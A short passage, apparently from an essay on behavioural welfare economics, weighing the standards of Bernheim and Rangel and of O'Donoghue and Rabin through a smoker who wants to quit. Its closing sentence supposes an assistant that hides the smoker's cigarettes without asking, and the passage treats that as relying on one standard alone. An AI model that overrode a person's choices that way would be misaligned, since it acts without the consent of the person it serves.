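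Bernheim and Rangel are sympathetic to the idea that outsiders can sometimes improve on people's choices, but want those outsiders to state and justify their assumptions about which choices count. O'Donoghue and Rabin advise checking whether a conclusion holds under other standards, and report that long-run utility and agreement among all selves often lead to the same conclusion. The smoker should quit by both standards, so all thirty selves would support an assistant that helped to plan this. An assistant that hid today's cigarettes without asking would be relying on the long-run standard alone.
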